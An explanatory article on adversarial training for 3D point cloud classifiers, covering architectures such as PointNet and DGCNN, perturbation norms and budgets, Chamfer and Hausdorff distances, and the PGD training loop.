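# Adversarial training for point cloud classification under Lp perturbation budgets, compared with images

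## Point clouds, their classifiers and adversarial training

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning classifier on inputs that an attacker has altered to make the classifier fail. Researchers developed it for image recognition in the 2010s and later applied it to other kinds of data, including point clouds. A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that together trace the surface of an object. Lidar scanners, which measure distances with laser light, and depth cameras produce point clouds as raw output. A program can also make one by sampling points from the surface of a computer-aided design (CAD) model. A point cloud classifier gives the whole set one label, such as "chair" or "airplane".

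Self-driving cars and robots rely on such sensors, which is the usual reason for wanting a classifier that withstands attack. *Beyond Defenses* (Alonso, Li and Li, 2026) lists driving, robotics and 3D scene understanding as the safety-critical uses. Most of the experiments, however, use single objects already separated from their surroundings, and the attacker changes coordinates in a file rather than the physical object in front of the sensor.

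### Sets of points and grids of pixels

A point cloud with n points is a set {p₁, …, pₙ} in which each point has three coordinates (x, y, z). Some data also include colour or surface direction, but most work on classification uses the coordinates alone. Computers usually store the set as an n×3 matrix with one row per point. Reordering the rows doesn't change the object that the matrix describes, so a classifier should give the same answer for all n! possible orders.

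Pixels in an image have fixed positions, so an attacker can change a pixel's value but cannot change which pixels are next to it. In a point cloud, a point's neighbours are the points close to it, so changing its coordinates can also change which points are its neighbours.

Pixel values in an 8-bit image are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and attacks clip their results to stay in that range, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Point coordinates vary continuously and have no natural limits, so researchers rescale each object before use. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, fit it into a sphere of radius 1. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, fit it into a cube from −1 to 1 along each axis. The size of a perturbation is then a length in these rescaled units, so a shift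 of 0.05 is one fortieth of the cube's edge.

### How the classifiers work

Most point cloud classifiers share a common form, which Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, write as a chain of three functions:

$$f(X) = \sigma(\rho(\Phi(X)))$$

The layers Φ turn each point into a longer list of numbers, its features. Reordering the rows of X reorders the rows of features in the same way. The function ρ is symmetric pooling, which merges all the point features into one vector regardless of their order. Max pooling, the most common choice, keeps the largest value of each feature over all points. The final layers σ turn the pooled vector into one score per class.

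Besides symmetric pooling, one could handle the ordering problem by sorting the points first, or by feeding them to a sequence model in many random orders during training. Sorting fails because no ordering of points in space remains stable under small movements, so two points that lie close together can land far apart in the list. Qi and colleagues compared the options on ModelNet40, a collection of CAD models. An ordinary network classified 24.2% of objects correctly with unsorted points and 45.0% with sorted points. A sequence model reached 78.5%, average pooling 83.8% and max pooling 87.1%.

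Four architectures recur in the work on adversarial training.

**PointNet** applies the same small network to each point separately to compute 1,024 features per point, then max-pools each feature over the whole cloud. Two smaller networks, called T-Nets, predict matrices that bring the coordinates and the intermediate features into a standard alignment. Only points that supply the maximum for at least one feature affect the pooled vector, and these "critical points" roughly trace the object's skeleton.

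**PointNet++** (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) extends PointNet to capture local structure. It picks well-spread centres by farthest point sampling, which repeatedly takes the point farthest from those already chosen, and runs a small PointNet on the points around each centre. It then repeats the process on the resulting features, so each successive level covers larger regions of the object.

*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced **DGCNN**, which links each point to its nearest neighbours, 20 in the standard setting. Its EdgeConv operation computes features for each link from the point and its difference from the neighbour, then takes the maximum over the point's links. The network rebuilds the links at each layer from distances between features, so points on similar parts of an object, such as the legs of a table, can become neighbours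 even if they are far apart.

The **Point Cloud Transformer (PCT)**, by Guo, Mu and colleagues (2020), uses attention, a weighted sum that lets each point use information from every other point. It first computes features from the coordinates and from local groups of points, then applies four attention layers. Each layer processes the difference between its input and the attention result. PCT then pools the features by maximum and by average and joins the two vectors.

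PointNet, PointNet++ and DGCNN are old designs by the standards of machine learning, but the field still uses them. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), for example, test their defence on all three in *APC*. Using the same models makes results easier to compare across years, but it leaves newer architectures less well examined.

### The datasets

ModelNet40, the most common benchmark, has 12,311 CAD models in 40 categories, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. Researchers usually sample 1,024 points from the surface of each model. Wu and colleagues introduced the parent collection, ModelNet, in *3D ShapeNets* (2014). They downloaded models from the web, paid online workers to check the category labels and removed stray items such as floors by hand, which left 151,128 models in 660 categories. ModelNet10 is a smaller subset with 4,899 models in ten categories of household objects, such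 as beds, desks and toilets.

CAD models are complete and free of noise, unlike real scans. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (Uy, Pham and colleagues, 2019) therefore introduced ScanObjectNN, a dataset built from scans of indoor scenes. It has 2,902 objects in 15 categories, and many of the objects have holes or missing parts. The easiest version contains only the objects, others include pieces of the background, and the hardest also shifts, rotates and rescales the box that cuts each object out of the scene.

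Even without an attacker, accuracy drops sharply when a classifier trained on CAD models is tested on scans. In the same authors' benchmark, DGCNN classified 92.2% of ModelNet40 test objects correctly. After training on ModelNet40, it classified only 49.3% correctly on the easiest version of ScanObjectNN, restricted to the 11 categories the two datasets share. When trained on the scans themselves, it reached 86.2% on the easiest version and 78.1% on the hardest, with all 15 categories. A result on ModelNet40 alone is therefore weak evidence of how a classifier will perform on sensor data.

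### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong even though it is very close to one the classifier gets right. For a point cloud x whose n points the attacker may move, the adversarial example is x + δ, where δ is an n×3 matrix of small shifts. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The examples below mostly use an L∞ budget, which limits the change to each coordinate.

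A point cloud classifier that withstands accidental damage may still be vulnerable to an attacker. In tests by Qi and colleagues, PointNet lost only 3.8 percentage points of accuracy when half of the points were removed at random, yet attacks that move each point slightly can defeat it almost completely. This is partly because small shifts chosen by an attacker add up across many coordinates. Suppose a classifier's score were a weighted sum of the coordinates, with weights wᵢ. Shifting every coordinate by ε in the harmful direction would change the score by ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which grows with the number of coordinates, whereas random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. A cloud of 1,024 points has 3,072 coordinates, as many values as a 32×32 colour image. Real networks are approximately linear over short distances, and Alonso and colleagues extend the argument from images to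 point clouds on that basis.

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an input with true label y drawn from the data distribution 𝒟, and L is the loss, which is large when the network gives the true label a low probability. S is the set of all perturbations within the budget.

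The inner maximisation is the attack. It holds the network fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ to make the loss small even on these worst cases. In practice, for each batch of training objects, the program searches for a harmful perturbation, adds it, and then updates the parameters as usual on the perturbed objects. Standard training uses only unperturbed data, and its formula is the same without the maximum.

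The objective is appealing because a small enough worst-case loss on an object guarantees that no perturbation in S can change its classification. But this guarantee requires solving the inner problem exactly, which nobody can do for a deep network in reasonable time. Adversarial training therefore depends heavily on the quality of the attack, because a search that stops short of the true maximum underestimates the worst case and trains the network against weaker perturbations than the formula specifies.

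### FGSM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack in common use. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it for images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). It takes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for every coordinate whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss, and moves each coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction:

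$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

With a budget of 0.05, FGSM moves a point at (0.30, −0.12, 0.75) to (0.35, −0.17, 0.80) if the gradient is positive in the first and third coordinates and negative in the second. It needs only one gradient computation for the whole cloud, so it takes little compute. Its weakness is that the gradient describes the loss only near the original cloud, and the best direction may change as the points move.

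Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each of them:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the budget if a step has left it. Under an L∞ budget, Π clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. PGD usually starts from a random position inside the budget. PGD-k takes k steps, so PGD-200 is slower but more thorough than PGD-7.

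Mądry and colleagues gave evidence that PGD is close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. They ran it from 100,000 random starting positions around individual test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers far above the rest. From this they conjectured that a network robust to PGD would resist other gradient-based attacks. The evidence concerns images, and it does not rule out rare, much worse perturbations that gradient-based attacks fail to find. Sun, Koenig and colleagues nevertheless adopted L∞ PGD for point clouds, partly because of that work.

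Clean accuracy, also called nominal or standard accuracy, is the share of unperturbed test objects that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy, or adversarial accuracy, is the share of test objects it labels correctly after a stated attack has perturbed them within a stated budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a stronger attack can only lower it. It is therefore an upper limit on the share of objects that the classifier would label correctly under every perturbation within the budget.

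Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. Sun, Cao and colleagues trained PointNet, DGCNN and PCT on ModelNet40 and attacked them with PGD-200 under an L∞ budget of 0.05. After standard training with the default settings, PointNet had a clean accuracy of 88.0% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. DGCNN scored 91.3% and 2.9%, and PCT 91.9% and 0.0%. Adversarial training with PGD-7 at the same budget raised PointNet's robust accuracy against the PGD-200 attack to 33.6%.

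### From images to point clouds

Adversarial attacks were adapted to point clouds before adversarial training was. In *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* (2018), Xiang and colleagues fooled PointNet by moving existing points and by adding new ones, and reported a 100% success rate with unnoticeable perturbations. In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019), Liu, Yu and Su adapted FGSM, its iterative version and adversarial training to point clouds. At each training step, they averaged the loss on clean objects with the loss on objects perturbed by a one-step attack.

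In their first experiments, Liu and colleagues attacked PointNet on 16 hand-picked classes of ModelNet40, using ten steps and an L2 budget of 1 for the whole cloud, which limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation over all coordinates. The attack caused errors on 74.2% of the objects that the undefended network had classified correctly. Adversarial training cut this to 37.1%, but deleting outlying points before classification worked better, cutting it to 16.2%. Liu and colleagues concluded that point cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers.

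That conclusion rested on attacks that did not account for the deletion step. Sun, Koenig and colleagues designed adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence, against two later and more elaborate defences. DUP-Net removes outliers and then fills in the cloud with new points, while GvG-PointNet++ tries to detect and mask the features that an attacker has disturbed. The adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against both. The researchers then carried out the first in-depth study of adversarial training on point clouds, because that defence changes the network itself and does not depend on hiding useful gradients from the attacker.

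Adversarial training has kept this position. Jung and colleagues call it the most widely adopted of the defences that alter the model rather than clean the input. They say its main practical drawback is that every new model needs robust training from scratch, whereas a module that cleans the input can be reused with other classifiers.

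## Choosing the norm and the size of the perturbation budget

Adversarial training requires choosing the set S of allowed perturbations in the min-max objective. S is defined by a norm, which measures the size of a perturbation, and a number ε, which is the largest size allowed. Image researchers commonly use an L∞ budget of 8/255. Point cloud researchers use several norms, and even under L∞ their values of ε range from 0.01 to 0.45.

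A perturbation budget is a hard limit on the size of the perturbation, and some attacks don't use one. *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes PGD-style attacks, which keep the perturbation within a fixed limit, from those modelled on Carlini and Wagner's (C&W) widely used attack on image classifiers. A C&W attack adds the perturbation's size to the quantity that the attacker minimises, which discourages large perturbations but doesn't rule them out. Adversarial training normally uses the hard limit, which defines the range of perturbations the classifier should resist.

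### Four ways to limit a perturbation

Let δᵢ be the shift of point i, with three components δᵢ₁, δᵢ₂ and δᵢ₃, and let ‖δᵢ‖₂ be the straight-line distance that the point moves. The budgets in common use are:

$$L_\infty:\quad \max_{i,j}|\delta_{ij}|\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{per-point } L_2:\quad \max_{i}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon$$

$$\text{whole-cloud } L_2:\quad \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\varepsilon$$

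$$\text{number of changed points:}\quad \#\{i:\delta_i\neq 0\}\le k$$

An L∞ budget of ε lets every point move at once but keeps each one inside a cube with edge 2ε, centred on its original position. A point can move up to √3·ε towards a corner of the cube but only ε along an axis. For an ε of 0.05, these distances are 0.087 and 0.05. Rotating the object relative to the axes therefore changes which perturbations of its shape are permitted.

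A per-point L2 budget replaces the cube with a ball of radius ε, which is the same in every direction. Liu and colleagues preferred it to L∞ because FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a point whose three gradient components are all nonzero can move only along one of eight diagonals. Their per-point attack instead moves each point a distance ε in the direction of its gradient. However, the restriction to eight diagonals comes from the sign step. The L∞ budget permits any position inside the cube, and an attack with several steps can reach many of them.

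Under a whole-cloud L2 budget, the attacker can divide the total perturbation among the points in any way. With 1,024 points and an ε of 1, the attacker can move every point by 0.031, 100 points by 0.1, or a single point by 1, the radius of the unit sphere. Gradient attacks use most of the budget on the points with the largest gradients, so they tend to create outliers. Liu and colleagues saw such outliers under this budget but not under the per-point one, although the iterative attacks had similar success rates under both in their preliminary tests.

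A limit on the number of changed points doesn't restrict how far those points move. Liu and colleagues tested an attack that picks the most influential point at each of ten steps and shifts each of its coordinates by 0.5. It changes at most ten points, yet on PointNet its perturbations had an average whole-cloud L2 length of 2.6, more than twice that of any other attack in the comparison. Researchers therefore usually combine the count with a second limit. Sun, Cao and colleagues let the attacker add 100 points, each starting near an original point and staying within an L∞ budget of 0.05. They also allow an attack that deletes 100 points. They chose 100, about a tenth of the cloud, because they expected larger changes to be easy to detect.

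*Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* instead counts only the added points that lie farther from the object's surface than a set threshold. A count has no useful gradient, so the attack doesn't minimise it, and it serves only as an extra measure of the result.

### Converting one budget into another

Simple inequalities connect the norms. A point's straight-line shift is at most √3 times its largest coordinate change, and the whole-cloud length is at most √n times the largest shift of any point. Together these give:

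$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2^2\Big)^{1/2}\le\sqrt{3n}\,\max_{i,j}|\delta_{ij}|$$

For a cloud of n = 1,024 points, an L∞ budget of 0.05 allows a whole-cloud L2 change of up to √(3n) × 0.05 ≈ 2.77. A per-point L2 budget of 0.05 allows up to √n × 0.05 = 1.6.

These figures are upper limits, and a real attack may stay below them. When Liu and colleagues ran their one-step per-point attack on PointNet with a limit of 0.05, the perturbation's average L2 length over the whole cloud was 1.2, equivalent to moving about 576 of the 1,024 points by the full 0.05. Max pooling probably explains the shortfall, because a point that supplies no maximum receives no gradient.

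An L2 budget of 2.77 for the whole cloud includes every perturbation that an L∞ budget of 0.05 permits, but it also allows a single point to move 2.77, more than the side length of the [−1, 1] cube. Two budgets with the same maximum L2 norm can therefore allow very different attacks.

Dong and colleagues, who developed GvG-PointNet++, a defence that masks disturbed features, attacked it with a whole-cloud L2 budget of δ√(3n), where n is the number of points and δ is the root-mean-square change per coordinate. Sun, Koenig and colleagues reused the formula with δ at 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32, which for 1,024 points gives budgets of 4.43, 8.87 and 17.7. On ModelNet40, a 50-step PGD attack with the largest of these budgets reduced the model's accuracy to 2.7%. A 200-step PGD attack with the same loss and an L∞ budget of only 0.05 reduced it to 0.0%. The additional steps may explain part of the gap,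 but Sun, Koenig and colleagues attribute it to the norm. They argue that L∞ gives every point the same allowance and so disturbs many features at once, whereas the L2 attack concentrates on a few key points.

### Matched rows and reordered points

All these norms measure the row-by-row difference between two matrices, which assumes that row i of the attacked cloud is the same point as row i of the original. *Eidos* (Zhang et al., 2024) includes this condition in its definition of the Lp distance. Without it, the distance can be meaningless. For example, swapping the rows of a cloud with two points, (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), leaves the set of points unchanged, but the L∞ distance between the two matrices is 1 and the whole-cloud L2 distance is √2.

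The remedy proposed by Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann (2023), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks*, is to take the smallest distance over all reorderings:

$$\hat d(X,X')=\min_{P}\ d(X,PX')$$

Here P runs over all permutation matrices, which reorder the rows of X′. They require that a corrected distance stay the same under reordering, never exceed the original distance, and otherwise be as close to the original as possible. They prove that this minimum is the only function that meets all three requirements. The same construction can also ignore rotations and shifts of the whole object, but whether that is appropriate depends on the task. For example, a distance that ignores rotation cannot distinguish a handwritten 6 from a 9.

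Row order is not a problem for adversarial training itself. The attack changes coordinates in place, so each perturbed point stays matched to its original, and a classifier with symmetric pooling predicts the same class for every order. If such a classifier is robust to all perturbations within an Lp budget, it is also robust to every reordering of the perturbed clouds. Schuchardt and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models that share the symmetries of their task.

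An Lp distance is unreliable when it isn't known which points in two clouds correspond, for instance after a defence has resampled the object. If an attack has added or deleted points, the matrices have different sizes and cannot be subtracted. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2023) gives Chamfer and Hausdorff distances as the usual alternatives.

### Chamfer and Hausdorff distances

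Both distances start from each point of one cloud and find the nearest point of the other. Chamfer distance averages the results, and Hausdorff distance takes the largest:

$$C(A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert_2,\qquad h(A,B)=\max_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\lVert a-b\rVert_2$$

These one-sided forms measure only from A to B. The symmetric Chamfer distance adds C(A, B) and C(B, A), while the symmetric Hausdorff distance takes the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A). The direction of a one-sided distance matters. For example, if an attacker deletes half of the points, the one-sided Chamfer and Hausdorff distances from the attacked cloud to the original are both zero, because every remaining point coincides with an original one.

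Papers also differ on whether to square the distances. *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* uses a one-sided, squared Hausdorff distance. Jung and colleagues train their 2026 defence with a one-sided, squared Chamfer distance from the cleaned cloud to the original. If every point is 0.05 from its nearest original point, the Chamfer distance is 0.05 without squaring and 0.0025 with it, so readers need the formula to interpret a Chamfer value.

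Chamfer and Hausdorff distance differ in how much weight they give to outliers. Suppose an attack moves one of 1,024 points to a distance of 1 from the original cloud and leaves the rest in place. The unsquared one-sided Chamfer distance from the attacked cloud to the original is about 0.001, while the Hausdorff distance is 1. If instead every point moves 0.05 away from the surface, both distances are about 0.05. The single outlier is therefore about fifty times smaller than the slight swelling of the whole object under Chamfer distance, but about twenty times larger under Hausdorff distance.

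A Chamfer limit applies to the average shift rather than to any single one, so an attack can stay within it while moving a few points a long way. *3D Adversarial Augmentations for Robust Out-of-Domain Predictions* (2023) describes an attack that did this under a limit of 30 centimetres.

The choice of distance measure also changes which of two real attacks counts as the smaller perturbation. *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the distortion caused by several attacks against PointNet on ModelNet40. The KNN attack had about half the Chamfer distance of the AdvPC attack (0.00046 against 0.00089) but three times the Hausdorff distance (0.021 against 0.007).

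Chamfer distance has the advantage of barely penalising points that slide along the surface. On a densely sampled sphere, a point that slides a long way still lands close to some original point, while every Lp norm counts the full shift. *Adversarial shape perturbations on 3D point clouds* (2019) favours Chamfer distance for this reason. Its Chamfer attack also penalises the L2 norm and keeps each coordinate change below 1, so that no point can move arbitrarily far.

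In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues reject both measures as formal distance metrics, saying that neither satisfies the triangle inequality, which requires the distance from A to C to be no greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. They are right about Chamfer distance. If A contains only the point (0, 0, 0), C contains only the point (1, 0, 0), and B contains both, the symmetric Chamfer distance is 0.5 from A to B and 0.5 from B to C, but 2 from A to C.

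The ordinary symmetric Hausdorff distance satisfies the triangle inequality. If the distance from A to B is r and the distance from B to C is s, then every point of A is within r of some point of B, which is within s of some point of C. Every point of A is therefore within r + s of C, and the same argument works in reverse. The squared version in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds* violates the inequality. For single points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2.

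PGD must bring the cloud back within the budget after every step, which is easy with an Lp norm. This is a stronger reason to prefer Lp norms for adversarial training than the triangle inequality, which is a minor one. Many attacks combine Lp norms with Chamfer or Hausdorff distance. Tang and colleagues, for example, penalise both distances during the search and then clip the result to an L∞ budget. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence that reshapes the classifier's features, describes Chamfer distance as a frequent stand-in for L2.

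### Comparing 0.05 with 8/255 on images

Sun, Cao and colleagues justify their L∞ budget of 0.05 partly by analogy with images. On the [−1, 1] cube, 0.05 is 2.5% of the range of each coordinate, while an image budget of 8/255 is 3.1% of the range of pixel values, so by this measure the point cloud attacker has slightly less freedom.

The analogy is weaker than the numbers suggest, because only the point cloud attacker can change which points are neighbours. The gap between neighbouring points is therefore at least as relevant as the size of the box. For n points scattered at random over a surface of area A, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about:

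$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$$

A unit sphere has an area of 4π, so if 1,024 points are placed on it at random, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is about 0.055. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.05 can move each point by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.087, which is larger than that spacing. Neighbouring points can therefore swap places, and DGCNN may then link different points.

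A budget that is a small share of the coordinate range can still be large relative to a thin object. If a tabletop is 0.1 thick in normalised units, an L∞ budget of 0.05 is only 2.5% of the range, but it is enough to make the upper and lower faces meet.

Liu and colleagues clipped each point's shift to the average nearest-neighbour distance in the clean cloud. In a ten-step attack on an undefended PointNet, with ModelNet40 and a whole-cloud L2 budget of 1, clipping lowered the success rate from 90.1% to 77.0%, so most of the attack's success didn't depend on conspicuous outliers. This limit also adapts to the number of points. With 2,048 points on the unit sphere, the average nearest-neighbour distance shrinks to 0.039, so a fixed ε of 0.05 becomes larger relative to the spacing.

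### How normalisation changes ε

ε is a length in rescaled units, so the physical distance it represents depends on the rescaling. If a car 4.5 metres long fills the range from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.05 corresponds to about 11 centimetres on the real car. For a cup 10 centimetres tall, the same shift corresponds to 2.5 millimetres.

The meaning of ε also depends on whether objects are scaled to fit a cube or a sphere. A box-shaped object that exactly fills the [−1, 1] cube has corners √3, or about 1.73, from the centre, so it must be shrunk by that factor to fit into a unit sphere. An ε of 0.05 in the sphere then corresponds to 0.087 in the cube. A ball, or a thin rod lying along one axis, has the same size under both normalisations, so ε needs no conversion. If both normalisations use the same centre, the conversion factor lies between 1 and √3 but varies from object to object, so no single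 number converts a sphere-based budget into a cube-based one.

Papers don't always make clear whether the researchers scaled each cloud to a unit sphere or a cube. A cloud inside the unit sphere also has all its coordinates between −1 and 1, so the phrase "normalised to [−1, 1]" fits both. In *PointDP*, Sun, Nie and colleagues describe a cube with edge length 2 and cite PointNet as a precedent, although PointNet scales objects to a sphere. Anyone reproducing a budget should check the scaling in the code that prepares the data.

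The effect of a budget also depends on the number of points, especially for whole-cloud L2. An attacker who spreads a whole-cloud L2 budget of 1 evenly can move each point 0.031 in a cloud of 1,024 points but only 0.022 in one of 2,048. L∞ and per-point L2 budgets allow each point the same shift in both clouds.

### Budgets in use

Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020) and Sun, Cao and colleagues (2021) both trained and tested with an L∞ budget of 0.05. Sun, Koenig and colleagues also attacked existing defences with L∞ budgets from 0.01 to 0.075. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained with a smaller L∞ budget of 0.02 in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification Models*, and their tests included an L∞ attack at 0.03.

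Much larger budgets appear in research on transfer attacks, which craft a perturbation against one model and then try it on another. Li and colleagues tested their defence against transfer attacks with L∞ budgets of 0.18 and 0.45. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) and a 2026 attack paper by Tang and colleagues use the same two values.

| Source | Budget | Use | Farthest move of one point | Largest whole-cloud L2 change |
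|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun, Koenig and colleagues; Sun, Cao and colleagues | L∞ 0.05 | Training and testing | 0.087 | 2.77 |
| Li and colleagues | L∞ 0.02 | Training | 0.035 | 1.11 |
| Li and colleagues | L∞ 0.03 | Testing | 0.052 | 1.66 |
| Li and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | L∞ 0.18 | Transfer attacks | 0.31 | 9.98 |
| Li and colleagues; Tang and colleagues | L∞ 0.45 | Transfer attacks | 0.78 | 24.9 |
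| Liu and colleagues | Per-point L2 0.05 | Testing | 0.05 | 1.60 |
| Liu and colleagues | Whole-cloud L2 1 | Training and testing | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dong and colleagues' formula, reused by Sun, Koenig and colleagues | Whole-cloud L2 δ√(3n), δ = 0.08 to 0.32 | Testing | 4.43 to 17.7 | 4.43 to 17.7 |
| Alonso and colleagues | L2 0.05, scope unspecified | Training | 0.05 | 0.05 or 2.26 |

The last two columns are geometric limits for 1,024 points, or 2,048 for Alonso and colleagues. They don't account for any other restriction that an attack applies.

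For transfer attacks, the nominal budget is a poor guide to the typical perturbation size, because penalties on distortion often keep perturbations well below the limit. Tang and colleagues crafted AdvPC perturbations against PointNet on ModelNet40 and tested them on DGCNN. Raising the L∞ budget from 0.18 to 0.45 increased the success rate only from 22.4% to 22.6%. For CFG, a stronger transfer attack, the same increase raised the rate from 39.3% to 49.3%, so the limit does matter for some methods.

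In May 2026, Alonso and colleagues trained with 20 PGD steps under an L2 bound of 0.05, on clouds of 2,048 points in a unit sphere, but didn't specify whether the bound applies to each point or to the whole cloud. A per-point bound lets every point move up to 0.05, while a whole-cloud bound, spread evenly, lets each point move only 0.0011.

Their results suggest that the bound applies to the whole cloud rather than to each point. An undefended PointNet was still 80.02% accurate on ModelNet40 under their PGD-20 L2 attack, for which they give no separate test budget. If that attack used a per-point bound of 0.05, it could have reached every perturbation within L∞ 0.028. Sun, Koenig and colleagues found that PGD-200 at L∞ 0.025 reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 to 3.5%. The two tests used different numbers of steps and points, but a gap this wide is hard to explain unless the L2 bound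 was much tighter than 0.05 per point. This inference assumes that the test used the same bound as the training.

### Whether people can still recognise the object

Adversarial training keeps the original label for every perturbed cloud, so ε must be small enough that a perturbed chair is still a chair. This requirement is weaker than invisibility, which attackers usually aim for, because a person may notice that a cloud is noisy and still name the object correctly.

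Researchers disagree about how far points can be perturbed before people struggle to recognise the object. In 2020, Sun, Koenig and colleagues chose an L∞ budget of 0.05 by judgement, noting that no quantitative study had measured how much perturbation people tolerate, and printed examples they considered recognisable. A year later, Sun, Cao and colleagues described clouds perturbed by 0.05 as "at the edge of correct human predictions". Li and colleagues reported that objects were already difficult for people to recognise at 0.03. They therefore avoided PGD, which displaces the points randomly before taking its first gradient step, and used the basic iterative method, which takes similar steps but starts from the clean cloud.

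Different scaling could explain some of this disagreement. If one group fits a box-shaped object into a sphere and another fits it into a cube, 0.03 in the first equals 0.052 in the second. Display choices such as dot size and viewing angle may also affect what people see. Neither side supports its threshold with measurements of human accuracy, so both figures are best treated as rough impressions.

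The kind of perturbation also matters, and ε alone doesn't capture it. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* (2019) draws on psychological research showing that people judge the shape of a surface from cues such as motion, texture, shading and outlines. Point clouds have no texture or shading, so viewers rely mostly on depth and outline, and a few outliers can make the outline look spiky. This suggests that people would notice a whole-cloud L2 attack with outliers sooner than one with the same L2 length spread over all points. Even a fairly large L2 perturbation can be hard to see, though. Sun, Koenig and colleagues considered their C&W examples against DUP-Net almost indistinguishable from clean clouds, at an average L2 length of 1.62.

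Some attack designers choose the direction or location of the shifts to make them less noticeable. Liu and colleagues projected the shifted points back onto the object's surface, which made their attack the least noticeable of those they tried but cut its success rate against PointNet on ModelNet40 from 90.1% to 26.0%. The attack in *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) instead moves points at right angles to the surface, by a strictly limited distance. *Hide in Thicket* (2024) relies on the intuition that people notice changes more in some parts of an object than in others, and its attack hides the changes in geometrically complex areas. If that intuition is right, a single ε for all points is too large on smooth surfaces or too small on intricate ones.

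Researchers have tested related attacks on people. *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022) showed 20 participants a random mixture of clean clouds and clouds altered by backdoor attacks. In these attacks, an attacker plants modified objects in the training data so that the trained classifier reacts to a hidden trigger. The study compared types of trigger, not values of ε, so its results cannot be used to choose between 0.03 and 0.05. That would require asking people to name objects at several budgets, with the normalisation, number of points and display held constant.

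## Setting up the training loop

Once a researcher has chosen a norm and a value of ε, the training loop alternates between attacking the current network and updating it. The steps below follow the L∞ recipe that Sun, Cao and colleagues used in 2021:

1. Take a batch of training objects, sample 1,024 points from each, and rescale every cloud to fit the [−1, 1] cube. Apply any random augmentation, such as jittering the points or moving the whole object slightly.
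2. Add a different random number between −ε and ε to every coordinate.
3. Hold the network's weights fixed and repeat k times: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the coordinates, move the points by a step of size α that raises the loss, and project the result back into the budget around the clean cloud.
4. Compute the loss on the perturbed clouds with their original labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.

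The program then discards the perturbed clouds and moves on to the next batch. An epoch is one pass through all the training objects, and Sun, Cao and colleagues trained for 250 epochs. The network changes after every batch, so the program computes a new perturbation each time an object reappears.

Normalisation has to come before the attack. Rescaling a perturbed cloud would move its points again, and the final shifts could then exceed ε.

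### Projection

Projection acts on the total shift δ from the clean cloud, not on the latest step alone. It replaces δ with the nearest shift that the budget allows:

$$L_\infty:\quad \delta_{ij}\leftarrow\max(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ \delta_{ij}))$$

$$\text{per-point } L_2:\quad \delta_i\leftarrow\delta_i\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}\right)$$

$$\text{whole-cloud } L_2:\quad \delta\leftarrow\delta\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right)$$

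In the last formula, ‖δ‖₂ is the length over all coordinates of all points, so a single factor shrinks the whole perturbation.

Suppose several steps have shifted a point by (0.06, −0.02, 0.03) and ε is 0.05. The L∞ projection clips only the first coordinate, which gives (0.05, −0.02, 0.03) and changes the direction of the shift. The original shift is 0.07 long, so the per-point L2 projection multiplies it by 5/7, which gives about (0.043, −0.014, 0.021) and preserves its direction.

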